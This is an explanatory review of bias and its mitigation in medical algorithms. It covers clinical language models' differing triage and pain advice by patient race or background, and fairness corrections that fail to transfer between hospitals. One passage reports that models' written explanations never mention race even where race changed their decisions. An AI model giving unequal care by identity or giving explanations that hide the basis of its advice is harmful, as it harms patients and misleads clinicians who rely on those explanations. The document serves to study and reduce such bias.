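Donor kidneys are scarce everywhere. In the United States in 2021, the average wait for a kidney from a deceased donor was five years, and more than half of the candidates on the list could expect to die or leave it before receiving one. Almost everyone on the list would benefit from a transplant, so the threshold t does not help in choosing among them, and the cut-off depends on how many kidneys are available.

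Suppose 100 kidneys are available for two groups of 150 candidates each. A transplant adds eight years of life for a patient in group A and seven for a patient in group B, perhaps because B's patients have worse access to care afterwards. Giving every kidney to A adds 800 years in total. Splitting them equally adds 750, which is 50 fewer, but lets 50 people in B get a transplant they otherwise would not. This is not levelling down, because each kidney that A gives up goes to someone in B. A pluralist egalitarian can reasonably prefer the equal split despite the lost years, especially if B's poorer results stem from past neglect.

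Maximising the total also makes the allocation very sensitive to small differences. If a policy-maker valued each year of life in B 15% more, the same rule would give every kidney to B. The result would be less extreme with real patients, who vary much more within groups, but the example shows why the total alone is a poor guide to allocating scarce resources.

Equality and benefit do not always conflict when resources are scarce. In the care programme that ranked patients by cost, for example, a better target could serve both. Where they do conflict, Coots and colleagues accept that policy-makers may prefer some parity in transplants, even if a healthier Black patient sometimes goes ahead of a sicker White one. They want policy-makers to make that choice openly in the kidney allocation rules, rather than through an equation that understates Black patients' kidney function.

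## Bias and its mitigation in clinical language models

The models discussed so far predict one target and produce a score or flag that leads to a set action. A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, most of it not medical, and its developers then train it further to follow instructions. The same model can summarise a note, suggest a diagnosis or advise a patient whether to go to hospital, so developers have no single set of labels to correct or threshold to adjust.

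Bias in language models also has a different source, because a model learns to associate groups with the illnesses, habits or crimes that appear alongside them in its training text. A single word in a patient's note can trigger these associations. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found a feature inside Google's Gemma 2 models that responded to "African American" and also to cocaine use and incarceration.

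### The counterfactual vignette test

To test for this kind of bias, researchers write a short case (a vignette), change only the words that identify the patient's group, and compare the model's answers. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) writes each altered case as

x_ij = x_i ⊕ c_j,

where x_i is the original case and c_j is one added phrase, such as a statement that the patient is uninsured. The symptoms, vital signs and examination findings stay the same. If f is the model's answer expressed as a number, such as a pain rating, the average effect of the phrase over n cases is

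(1/n) Σ_i [f(x_ij) − f(x_i)].

Researchers had to estimate the direct effect of race or sex from hospital records, but with a language model they can measure a similar effect by running the same prompt again with only the patient's race or sex changed.

Measuring bias by changing the patient's race in a prompt requires a baseline, because language models often answer the same prompt differently on different runs. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites an experiment in which a clinical model changed its action in 8.7% of repeated pairs, and in 17.9% of those about controlled drugs. If 10% of answers change when the patient's race changes, the cause may be this run-to-run variation rather than race.

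The words used to signal race can also affect the results. Young and Matthews also signalled race through names alone, using two names for each group. Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate White men's pain slightly lower than everyone else's, but nearly all of the difference came from one name, Greg Baker. The other White man's name got ratings like everyone else's. If Greg Baker had been the only White man's name in the study, the difference would have looked like racial bias.

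A model can pass the test and still give bad advice, because the test does not detect errors that affect every group equally or bias already in the record. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating in each case, and four models copied that number in 61% to 100% of their answers. If a nurse records too low a rating for a Black patient, a model that copies it will repeat the error and still pass the test.

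The test also cannot show whether a change in advice is wrong. Abdominal pain raises the possibility of an ectopic pregnancy in a woman but not in a man, and a homeless patient may need a hospital bed when someone with a home could safely leave. Race is harder to judge. Uterine fibroids are more common in Black women, so race may be relevant to a doctor estimating risk from very little information. But Ahsan and Wallace argue that race should not affect the answer when the task is to find evidence of fibroids in a patient's detailed notes.

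### Large vignette studies

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models from that year, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, on 500 emergency cases. Each case had one version without a group label and 23 with labels such as Black, unhoused or high-income. The effects on triage were small. Across all the models, the labels Black, Native American, unhoused and transgender each raised urgency by less than two points on a scale of 0 to 100.

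The effects on mental health assessments were much larger. GPT-4o was 73% more likely to recommend one for unhoused patients than for patients without a label. A later, expanded study covered 1,000 cases and 32 patient backgrounds, with more than 1.7 million responses, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models in the expanded study recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for others. They also recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients.

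In a follow-up, *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 100 cases and found the opposite pattern for mental health referrals. The models referred Black transgender women to mental health services 12.2 percentage points less often than unlabelled patients, and homeless patients 7.7 points less often. The differences shrank when the case contained clearer diagnostic information. Since the direction of the bias depends on the complaint, a developer could not correct it with a fixed adjustment for each group.

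Newer models have shown smaller racial differences, but some of the tests were weak. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) examined OpenAI's consumer health tool in January 2026, when it ran on a GPT-5-mini model. In cases that needed prompt care, the tool's advice was not urgent enough for 17.0% of patients labelled Black and 14.3% of patients whose race was not given. The difference was not significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.51 to 7.53, so the odds of receiving such advice could be anywhere from about half to more than seven times as high for Black patients. The tool's advice was also not urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses about two developing emergencies, a failure that a comparison by race would not reveal.

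Young and Matthews ran a much larger test in November 2026. They used 17 models, some with more than one setting, on six cases of their own and 50 from Q-Pain, a public set of clinician-written pain cases. None of their 1,386 comparisons between patient groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. On the Q-Pain cases, the largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points on a ten-point scale. Six differences were significant when they corrected only within each model, and all favoured Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, offered opioids to Black patients about ten percentage points more often than to White men.

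This is good evidence that these models do not reproduce doctors' undertreatment of Black patients' pain in short, tidy cases. It is weaker for opioid decisions, where differences of several percentage points remain possible. The commercial models were small, inexpensive ones such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The newest model tested was Beam, released in October 2026, but none of these studies tested the most capable models available at the end of that year.

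The choice of model affected the recommended opioid dose more than the patient's race did. For a White man, the share of answers recommending the higher dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models. The same model, Gemma 3, recommended it about 25 percentage points more often when run through a commercial service than on the researchers' own computer. A hospital therefore needs to test the exact set-up it plans to use.

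### Teams of models and "disparity laundering"

Some developers have several copies of a language model discuss a case before deciding, hoping that discussion will correct individual mistakes. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether it also corrects racial differences. They took 120 real emergency cases and changed only the patient's race, as in "a 47-year-old Black male". Five copies of a model each rated the case from 1 (most urgent) to 5, then revised their answers over two rounds after seeing some of the others' answers. A final step combined the five answers into one decision.

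The researchers tested five open-weight models (Qwen3, Mistral Small 3.1, MedGemma, Phi-4 and Llama 3.3) in four team structures that varied which copies could see one another's answers. They ran each of the 20 combinations three times. In 57 of the 60 runs, the teams gave the Black version more urgent triage on average than the White version. In the other three, the averages were equal.

The gaps were small, 0.019 to 0.069 of a triage level, equivalent to a net shift of one level in about two to eight of the 120 cases. In one Qwen3 team, 23 of 360 paired decisions were more urgent for the Black version, 6 for the White version, and 331 were the same. Random variation should change about as many decisions in each direction, so this imbalance is better evidence of bias than the number of changed answers. Because the 57 runs reuse the same cases and models, they are not independent confirmations.

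Wang and colleagues call this "disparity laundering" because each decision looks like a reasonable consensus, and the difference appears only when someone compares the two versions. A team with one copy of each model also favoured the Black version in all three runs. The evidence is weaker for their claim that every model has a team structure that amplifies the gap. Some of the increases amount to less than one case in 120, and one structure counted as amplifying although discussion did not change its gap.

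### Whether more urgent triage is a harm

More urgent triage may seem beneficial, and it contrasts with a known pattern in hospitals. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which Black men were 41% more likely than White women to be rated less urgent than they were.

Wang and colleagues still count the shift as a harm. Emergency departments have limited staff, so seeing one patient sooner can make another wait longer, and unnecessary tests and admissions carry risks. They also object in principle to care that depends on patients' identity rather than their needs.

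The case for giving two patients the same urgency rating when their records differ only in race is strong if the patients are equally ill. But if staff tend to understate Black patients' symptoms, patients with otherwise identical records may not be equally ill, and a slightly higher rating for the Black patient could be more accurate. Even then, raising the rating whenever a record contains the word "Black" would be a poor correction, because it would overstate the urgency of some patients whose records are accurate and do nothing for a patient whose record leaves out race. The hospital's ratings can't be used to check whether the higher rating is more accurate, since they may contain the same bias. It would be better to find out which symptoms staff understate and record them properly.

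### Instructions in the prompt

The simplest mitigation is to tell the model not to discriminate. Wang and colleagues added a fairness instruction to the final step and, separately, hid the patient's race from that step. In another test, they warned every copy of the model about stereotypes and told it to treat identical patients identically. The table shows how much more urgently the teams triaged the Black version of each patient, in levels per 100 cases, averaged over the four team structures.

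| Model | No mitigation | Fairness instruction at final step | Race hidden at final step | Warning to every copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| Mistral | 4.2 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 6.5 |
| MedGemma | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 7.4 |
| Phi-4 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| Llama | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 7.6 |

Changing the final step had little effect because the five answers it combined already contained the gap. The warning changed decisions in the wrong direction, possibly because it mentioned race and so made the label more prominent.

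A similar instruction worked better for Ahsan and Wallace, who asked Gemma 2 models yes-or-no questions about patients. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the racial gap in four of five tasks. In the fifth, on cocaine abuse, the models overcorrected and became more likely to answer "yes" for White patients. The researchers measured how strongly the models leaned towards "yes", not how many answers changed. The original gaps would move a 50% chance of "yes" to between 54% and 62%, so many clear-cut answers would probably have stayed the same. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, describes prompts as promising, but these results suggest that a hospital should repeat the vignette test after adding one.

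Removing race from all the input text makes the Black and White versions of a case identical, so the model has no basis for treating them differently. Wang and colleagues found that this did not make triage noticeably less accurate. But a name, a dialect or an insurance plan can still reveal race.

Wang and colleagues prefer an alternative in which each of the five copies is given a different description of the patient, as White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or without a race. They report that this reduces the gap by up to 94%. That figure compares the outputs of the copies given the Black and White descriptions, whereas the original gap was between two final decisions. The new system makes only one decision per case, so its final gap is zero by design, as it is when race is removed. The extra complexity would be worthwhile only if it helped with indirect clues to race, which this experiment did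 not test.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the model itself through further training. In one form, preference optimisation, developers train the model to favour the better of two answers. For example, they could train it to favour advice that stays the same when the patient's race changes. Young and Matthews mention a method of this type that Poulain and colleagues proposed after testing eight language models on clinical questions.

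The broader evidence that fine-tuning changes decisions is indirect. GPT-2 and GPT-3, which came before modern instruction training, recommended different pain treatment by race and gender on the Q-Pain cases. Recent models, which have had such training, show little difference by race or gender on the same cases. Young and Matthews think training is the simplest explanation, but newer models also differ in size and in the text they learned from.

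Their results also suggest that part of the effect depends on an explicit label. When the case stated the patient's race, 15 of 17 model set-ups rated Black patients' pain slightly higher than White patients'. When only a name signalled race, 12 did, and the differences were smaller. This could be because training made the models more cautious in response to the word "Black", though the researchers did not test this.

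### Suppressing features linked to race

Ahsan and Wallace tried to intervene inside a language model with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates the model's internal numbers into a long list of features. Only a few features are active at once, and each ideally corresponds to a recognisable idea. They looked for features that predicted whether a hospital patient was Black or White, although only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race.

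To test whether the strongest feature affected decisions, the researchers artificially raised its activity and asked the models whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller Gemma 2 model and 80 in the larger one. Raising the features for White patients changed the share by −1 point in the smaller model and 9 points in the larger one. These results show that the models contain a harmful association, but the test did not measure how strongly an ordinary note would trigger it.

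Ahsan and Wallace found no mention of race as a factor in the model reasoning they checked, and Wang and colleagues found none in 1,983 explanations from cases where the triage decision differed between the Black and White versions. A doctor therefore cannot rule out racial bias by asking a model to explain its advice.

Ahsan and Wallace then set the race feature to zero. In a simple test, they asked the models to invent patients with a given condition and counted how many were Black.

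| Condition | No mitigation | Instruction to avoid stereotypes | Feature suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Suppression changed the invented patients more than an instruction did, which could matter for teaching materials. But it had almost no effect on decisions about real patients' notes and pain cases, even when the researchers suppressed seven to nine features linked to race. The racial gap stayed the same in three of five tasks and narrowed only slightly in the other two.

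Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic cases, information about race may be spread across many features that also carry clinical meaning. Suppressing all of those features could remove signs of illness along with information about race. The same risk arises when developers erase group information from X-ray models.

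## Whether a correction holds in another hospital and reaches patients

Researchers usually test a fairness correction on patients from the same source as the training data. A hospital that buys the model may have older patients, different scanners and different diagnostic practices. Even if the correction holds there, patients benefit only if staff act on the fairer score and treatment follows.

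### 3,456 chest X-ray models

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on the MIMIC chest X-rays from Boston. They trained three models for each combination of four tasks, four patient attributes, six training methods and 12 settings. The tasks were detecting an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or a collapsed lung, and identifying X-rays with no finding. The attributes were age, race, sex, and race and sex together. The methods were standard training, resampling, GroupDRO, marginal and class-conditional adversarial erasure, and a general technique that averages a model's weights over the course of training.

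The researchers measured the error most likely to delay treatment in each model. For the three conditions, this was the share of ill patients the model missed. For "no finding", it was the share of patients with a finding whom the model labelled healthy. They compared patients aged 18 to 40 with those aged 80 and over, Black with White patients, women with men, and Black women with White men. Under standard training, the gap between the age groups reached 30 percentage points.

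Yang and colleagues then measured how strongly each model encoded the patient's group. Models with stronger encoding had wider gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.81 for age and an enlarged heart, 0.71 for race and fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex and a collapsed lung. They also resampled the test images until the disease was equally common in every combination of age and race, to see whether differences in prevalence explained the gaps. Some gaps shrank, but significant ones remained, so prevalence cannot explain all of them.

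The corrections worked on other Boston patients. Standard models for detecting an enlarged heart had a 20-point gap in missed cases between the youngest and oldest adults, and GroupDRO and adversarial erasure closed it while keeping a similar AUROC. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier benchmarks, in which no method reliably beat standard training, because those benchmarks judged the methods mainly by AUROC. Yang and colleagues looked at error rates at a threshold, which a method can equalise without ranking anyone's X-rays better.

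The fairer models had worse calibration across groups. The researchers measured each group's expected calibration error, the average distance between predicted risks and actual rates. For "no finding", models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration error, with correlations of −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex, −0.64 for race, and −0.45 for race and sex together. The impossibility theorems imply such a conflict, and here it was large enough to matter to a clinic that acts at a fixed risk threshold. Fairer models also had lower average precision, a measure of how many flagged patients have the condition, for both "no finding" and fluid around the lungs.

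### Fairer in Boston, less fair elsewhere

Yang and colleagues next tested the models on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. These collections differ greatly. For example, 0.3% of the Spanish X-rays show a collapsed lung, compared with 28.4% in one of the two Maryland collections.

Models with a higher AUROC in Boston also had a higher AUROC elsewhere, for every task and attribute. Fairness was much less predictable. In 5 of the 16 pairs of task and attribute, the correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was negative, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more pairs, it was positive but below 0.5. The correlations ranged from −0.50, for collapsed lung and the combination of race and sex, to 0.98, for fluid around the lungs and age. Of the outside collections, only the Californian one recorded race, so the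 results on racial fairness depend on a single comparison, between Boston and California.

To find out where a new gap came from, the researchers split it into parts. If W is the model's error rate for women and M its error rate for men, then

W_new − M_new = (W_home − M_home) + (W_new − W_home) − (M_new − M_home).

The gap in error rates between women and men at a new hospital equals the gap at the original hospital, plus the change for women, minus the change for men. For example, when a "no finding" model was trained in California, its error rates for women and men there differed by only 0.1 points. In Boston, the share of ill patients it declared healthy rose by 3.9 points among women and 0.8 among men, so the rate was 3.2 points higher for women than for men (the rounded figures give 3.0). A correction fitted in California can only reduce the original gap, which was already close to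 zero. Because the formula is just arithmetic, it shows which group's error rate rose most but not why.

A model can stay accurate overall while becoming unfair. Suppose it finds 80% of ill patients in both groups, and 900 of every 1,000 ill patients belong to group A. At a new hospital, its sensitivity rises to 81% in A and falls to 66% in B. Overall sensitivity is almost unchanged at 79.5%, but the gap between the groups has grown from zero to 15 points. AUROC can miss even more because it measures only ranking. If a new scanner lowers every score in group B by the same small amount, patients in B stay in the same order, but fewer of them cross the threshold.

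### Which differences between hospitals matter

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) sets out what has to stay the same between settings for each property of a model to carry over.

| What must be the same in both hospitals | What then carries over | A change that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of the recorded disease among patients with the same inputs | The chance that the model is wrong about a patient with those inputs | Doctors at one hospital diagnose the disease more readily |
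| The mix of inputs within each group | The gap in the share flagged | One group's patients are sicker at the new hospital |
| The mix of inputs among each group's ill patients, and among its healthy ones | The gaps in sensitivity and false positive rate | One group's cancers are at an earlier stage |

A hospital can meet the condition for accuracy but not the one for equal error rates. If an outreach clinic starts finding group B's cancers earlier, a given image may still indicate the same risk as before, but the model misses more of B's cancers because they are smaller and harder to see. The condition for equal error rates allows prevalence to change, which is why class-conditional erasure can still work when prevalence changes, as Parikh and colleagues proved.

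Schrouff and colleagues investigated which conditions failed in practice. They trained a model to recognise skin conditions on 12,024 American cases and tested it on 1,843 from Colombia, counting a prediction as correct if the right diagnosis was among the model's top three. In the American data, accuracy differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups, so a reviewer could reasonably have called the model fair. In the Colombian data, the largest difference was 12.86 points.

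They examined each possible cause of a difference between the two datasets separately. For instance, they weighted the patients to match on age and sex before testing whether the mix of diseases differed for other reasons. They found differences at every stage. The Colombian patients were older, three diseases differed significantly in frequency even after the weighting, and the images differed among patients with the same disease. In one subgroup of older women, the median case had three photographs in the American data and five in the Colombian data. None of the conditions in the table held, so there was no reason to expect any of the model's fairness to carry over.

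Fairness can even fail to transfer within one hospital. The same researchers trained a model on 17,641 patients in a Boston hospital's general intensive care units to predict stays of more than three days, then tested it on 10,442 patients in its cardiac units. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was about 7 points in both types of unit. But patients aged 45 to 64 had worse predictions than other groups in the general units and better ones in the cardiac units. A correction fitted in the general units to favour these patients would have widened the gap in the cardiac units.

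A hospital can partly estimate a model's error on its own patients before it starts using the model. Ulichney and Coston's method gives tested patients more weight to make up for untested ones, and also adjusts for differences between the old hospital's patients and the new one's. If patients of a certain type make up 10% of the old hospital's patients and 30% of the new one's, their weight triples. The new hospital has to supply patient records but no diagnoses. In tests on an American intensive care database, the method tracked a model's true error more closely than methods that corrected only one of the two problems. Calculating the estimate separately for each group could warn the hospital of a gap in error between groups. The method assumes that patients with the same record have the same risk in both hospitals, which nobody can check without outcomes from the new one.

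### Choosing a model for an unknown hospital

A developer who sells to many hospitals cannot study all of them first. Yang and colleagues therefore compared eight rules for choosing a model from the Boston data alone, after discarding models whose AUROC was well below that of the best standard model. They scored each rule by how much wider the chosen model's gap was than that of the fairest model available, across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute. Choosing the model that encoded least about the patient's group left smaller gaps in the outside data than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the models that were fairest in Boston for each training method, the one trained with marginal adversarial erasure transferred best.

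A likely reason is that a small gap in error rates can depend on a balance that exists only at the hospital where the model was developed. Suppose an enlarged heart is much more common among old patients in Boston, so a model raises its risk estimate for anyone who looks old. Developers can offset this by giving missed cases in young patients extra weight until the error rates match. The right weight depends on how closely age and disease are linked in Boston. At a hospital where the link is weaker, the offset is wrong and the gap reopens. A model that cannot detect patients' ages does not depend on this offset.

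The evidence for the rule is weaker than its p-values suggest. One p-value is about 10⁻⁹³, far smaller than 42 results per rule could produce, so the test probably counted 1,000 random redraws of the same results as separate evidence. The 42 results also share models and datasets, so they are not fully independent.

The good performance of erasure at outside hospitals fits the later futility theorem of Jones and colleagues, although in their experiments erasure helped mainly with one kind of bias. Adversarial training left most group information in place when Parikh and colleagues later tested it, so its advantage here may not come from erasure. Yang and colleagues measured encoding with a linear classifier, so their "least encoding" models may have contained group information that a more flexible test would have found.

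Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, erased linear information about sex, race and age from the representations of chest X-ray foundation models. This reduced the gaps between age groups in how often a model classified ill patients as healthy. The test is useful because they changed the encoding directly instead of comparing models that already encoded demographics differently. But they trained and tested on patients from one collection, and used the test patients' records when fitting the erasure, so the result provides little evidence about whether the correction would work in other hospitals.

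Outside tests can also be too small to show whether a correction works. *Reducing demographic bias in biomedical machine learning for cancer detection* reports that a correction called DeBias removed racial bias from a cancer blood test in independently collected samples. Before the correction, the test gave healthy African Americans significantly lower scores than other healthy people. The new samples came from 68 African American patients, three of whom (4.4%) had cancer. The uncorrected model's AUROC for this group was 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.27 to 1.00. Three cases are too few to show whether a correction helps the test find more cancers. The same laboratory also processed all the samples by the same protocol, which removed one of the differences a new hospital would bring.

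### A systematic review of 35 studies

Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, screened 11,579 records and kept 35 studies in which researchers had tried to reduce bias in a clinical algorithm. They ended the search in November 2022 to exclude the generation of models that followed ChatGPT. All 35 studies were retrospective, 29 used American data, and 28 dealt with racial or ethnic bias. Thirty (86%) reported success, three reported failure and two reported no effect.

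The 86% figure should not be read as the chance that a correction works, because the researchers in each study decided for themselves what counted as success. The studies shared no common measure or minimum improvement, and none reported asking patients or clinicians how large a reduction would matter. A study could therefore report success by chance. If a correction did nothing, and each measured gap was as likely to narrow as to widen, researchers with five independent gaps to choose from would find at least one that had narrowed 97% of the time.

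Gadhoumi and colleagues suspect that failures often go unpublished. In their review, every method that changed the data or the training was reported as a success, which is hard to reconcile with the large benchmarks, where fairness penalties often made predictions worse for everyone. The review's sorting of studies into successes and failures is also doubtful, because it lists the 2019 study of the care programme as one of two that found no effect, although changing that algorithm's target cut the recorded gap by 84%.

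The 35 studies support the claim that developers can often narrow a chosen gap in stored data. They use different measures, so they cannot show which method is best. They also contain no evidence about patients' care. The review overstates this evidence when it concludes that it "highlighted the effectiveness" of these strategies.

Gadhoumi and colleagues compared the studies with the stages that Duke Health, an American hospital system, uses to approve an algorithm. The first stage is development. The second is a silent evaluation, in which the model runs on current patients but staff do not see its output. A small group of staff then uses the model before it goes into general use with regular monitoring. None of the 35 corrections had got past development.

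Newer reviews describe similar shortages. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) covers 78 studies. In 27 of them, researchers tested a model at a centre that had supplied no training data, and accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 percentage points. Only 11 studies compared results across groups of mothers, and none reported a prospectively validated bias correction. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* ranks tests on another hospital's stored records above tests at the original hospital, but says they cannot replace a prospective trial, partly because a hospital's patients change over the years.

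The problem extends beyond fairness. *Revisiting Technical Bias Mitigation Strategies* (Djiberou Mahamadou and Trotsyuk, 2024) cites research in which only about 22% of health care AI implementations directly affected health outcomes.

### From a fairer score to treatment

The American kidney transplant correction changed care, but few steps were needed, because extra waiting time moves a candidate up the queue. With most clinical scores, more people have to do more things before care changes. The table shows what happens to ill patients in an imaginary clinic whose developers raise the model's sensitivity in group B from 70% to 80%.

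| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the patient | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Clinician acts on the flag | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| Patient receives the treatment | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Share of ill patients treated | 65% | 37% | 42% |

The developers have closed the gap in sensitivity, but the gap in treatment has only narrowed from 28 points to 23.

The correction may also change how clinicians respond. In the earlier example of separate thresholds, lowering B's threshold cut the share of correct flags in B from 64% to 50%. Doctors who notice this may start to ignore flags for patients in B. Developers also can't count on doctors to make up for a score's faults, since those who reviewed patients for the care programme did little to correct its bias.

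*Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (2026) reports that a model built on American registry data predicted lower chances of a birth after fertility treatment than models fitted to individual clinics. Estimates that are too low can discourage patients from trying treatment or block their funding, so patients can miss out on care even where it is available.

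Limited capacity can cancel the entire benefit of a correction. In the thresholds example, the original model flagged 460 patients, including 160 ill patients in A and 140 in B. The lower threshold raised the total to 560, including 160 ill patients in each group. If the clinic has only 460 places and fills them at random from the flagged patients, it sees about 131 ill patients in each group. The groups are now equal, but both are worse off than before. If it sees the patients with the highest scores first, it sees none of the 100 newly flagged patients, so the correction has no effect. The correction helps group B without harming A only if the clinic also adds places.

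Access to treatment depends mostly on factors outside the algorithm. A patient who cannot travel to a clinic or pay for a drug gains little from a better score, and transport or insurance may help that patient more than further work on the model.

### Retraining on records that the model has changed

Hospitals update their models with recent records, and once a model is in use, its flags affect what those records contain. Suppose groups A and B each have 200 ill patients, and a model flags 160 of them in A and 140 in B. Every flagged patient gets a definitive test. Doctors later discover half of the cases the model missed, and the rest go unrecorded. The new records then contain 180 cases in A and 170 in B. An audit based on these records would estimate sensitivity at 89% in A and 82% in B, a gap of 6.5 points when the true gap is 10. If doctors discovered none of the missed cases, the records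 would contain only cases the model had flagged, so the model would appear fair, with 100% sensitivity in both groups.

Successful treatment distorts the records in another way. Suppose the model flags 100 patients in each group who have a 40% risk of returning to hospital, and a support programme halves that risk. If 90% of the flagged patients in group A and 60% in group B get the support, 22 patients return in A and 28 in B. A new model trained on these outcomes, without data on who received support, will predict risks of 22% and 28% for patients whose risk without support is still 40%. At a threshold of 25%, the new model would not flag A's patients, so they would lose the support that had reduced their returns.

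A hospital can limit both effects. Records from a silent evaluation are especially valuable because staff have not yet seen the scores. After that, the hospital can test a random sample of unflagged patients in each group to estimate how many cases the model misses, and it can record who received which treatment. These steps cost money and mean extra tests for people who are probably healthy, but without them an audit of a model in use partly measures the model's influence.

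### Legal duties in the United States and the European Union

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A final rule in the Federal Register (2024) applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include triage flowcharts as well as software, according to Crowell's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. Hospitals and other covered organisations must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use these characteristics and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. They had to comply by 1 May 2025, but the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* describes the government's enforcement plans as unclear. In June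 2026, the US health department announced that a court had struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity but that the rule's core protections remained in effect (HHS, 2026). The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination, and to take measures against those biases. For AI in medical devices, the high-risk duties apply from 2 August 2028, according to *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data*. Neither the American rule nor the European act specifies a fairness criterion or a maximum gap between groups.
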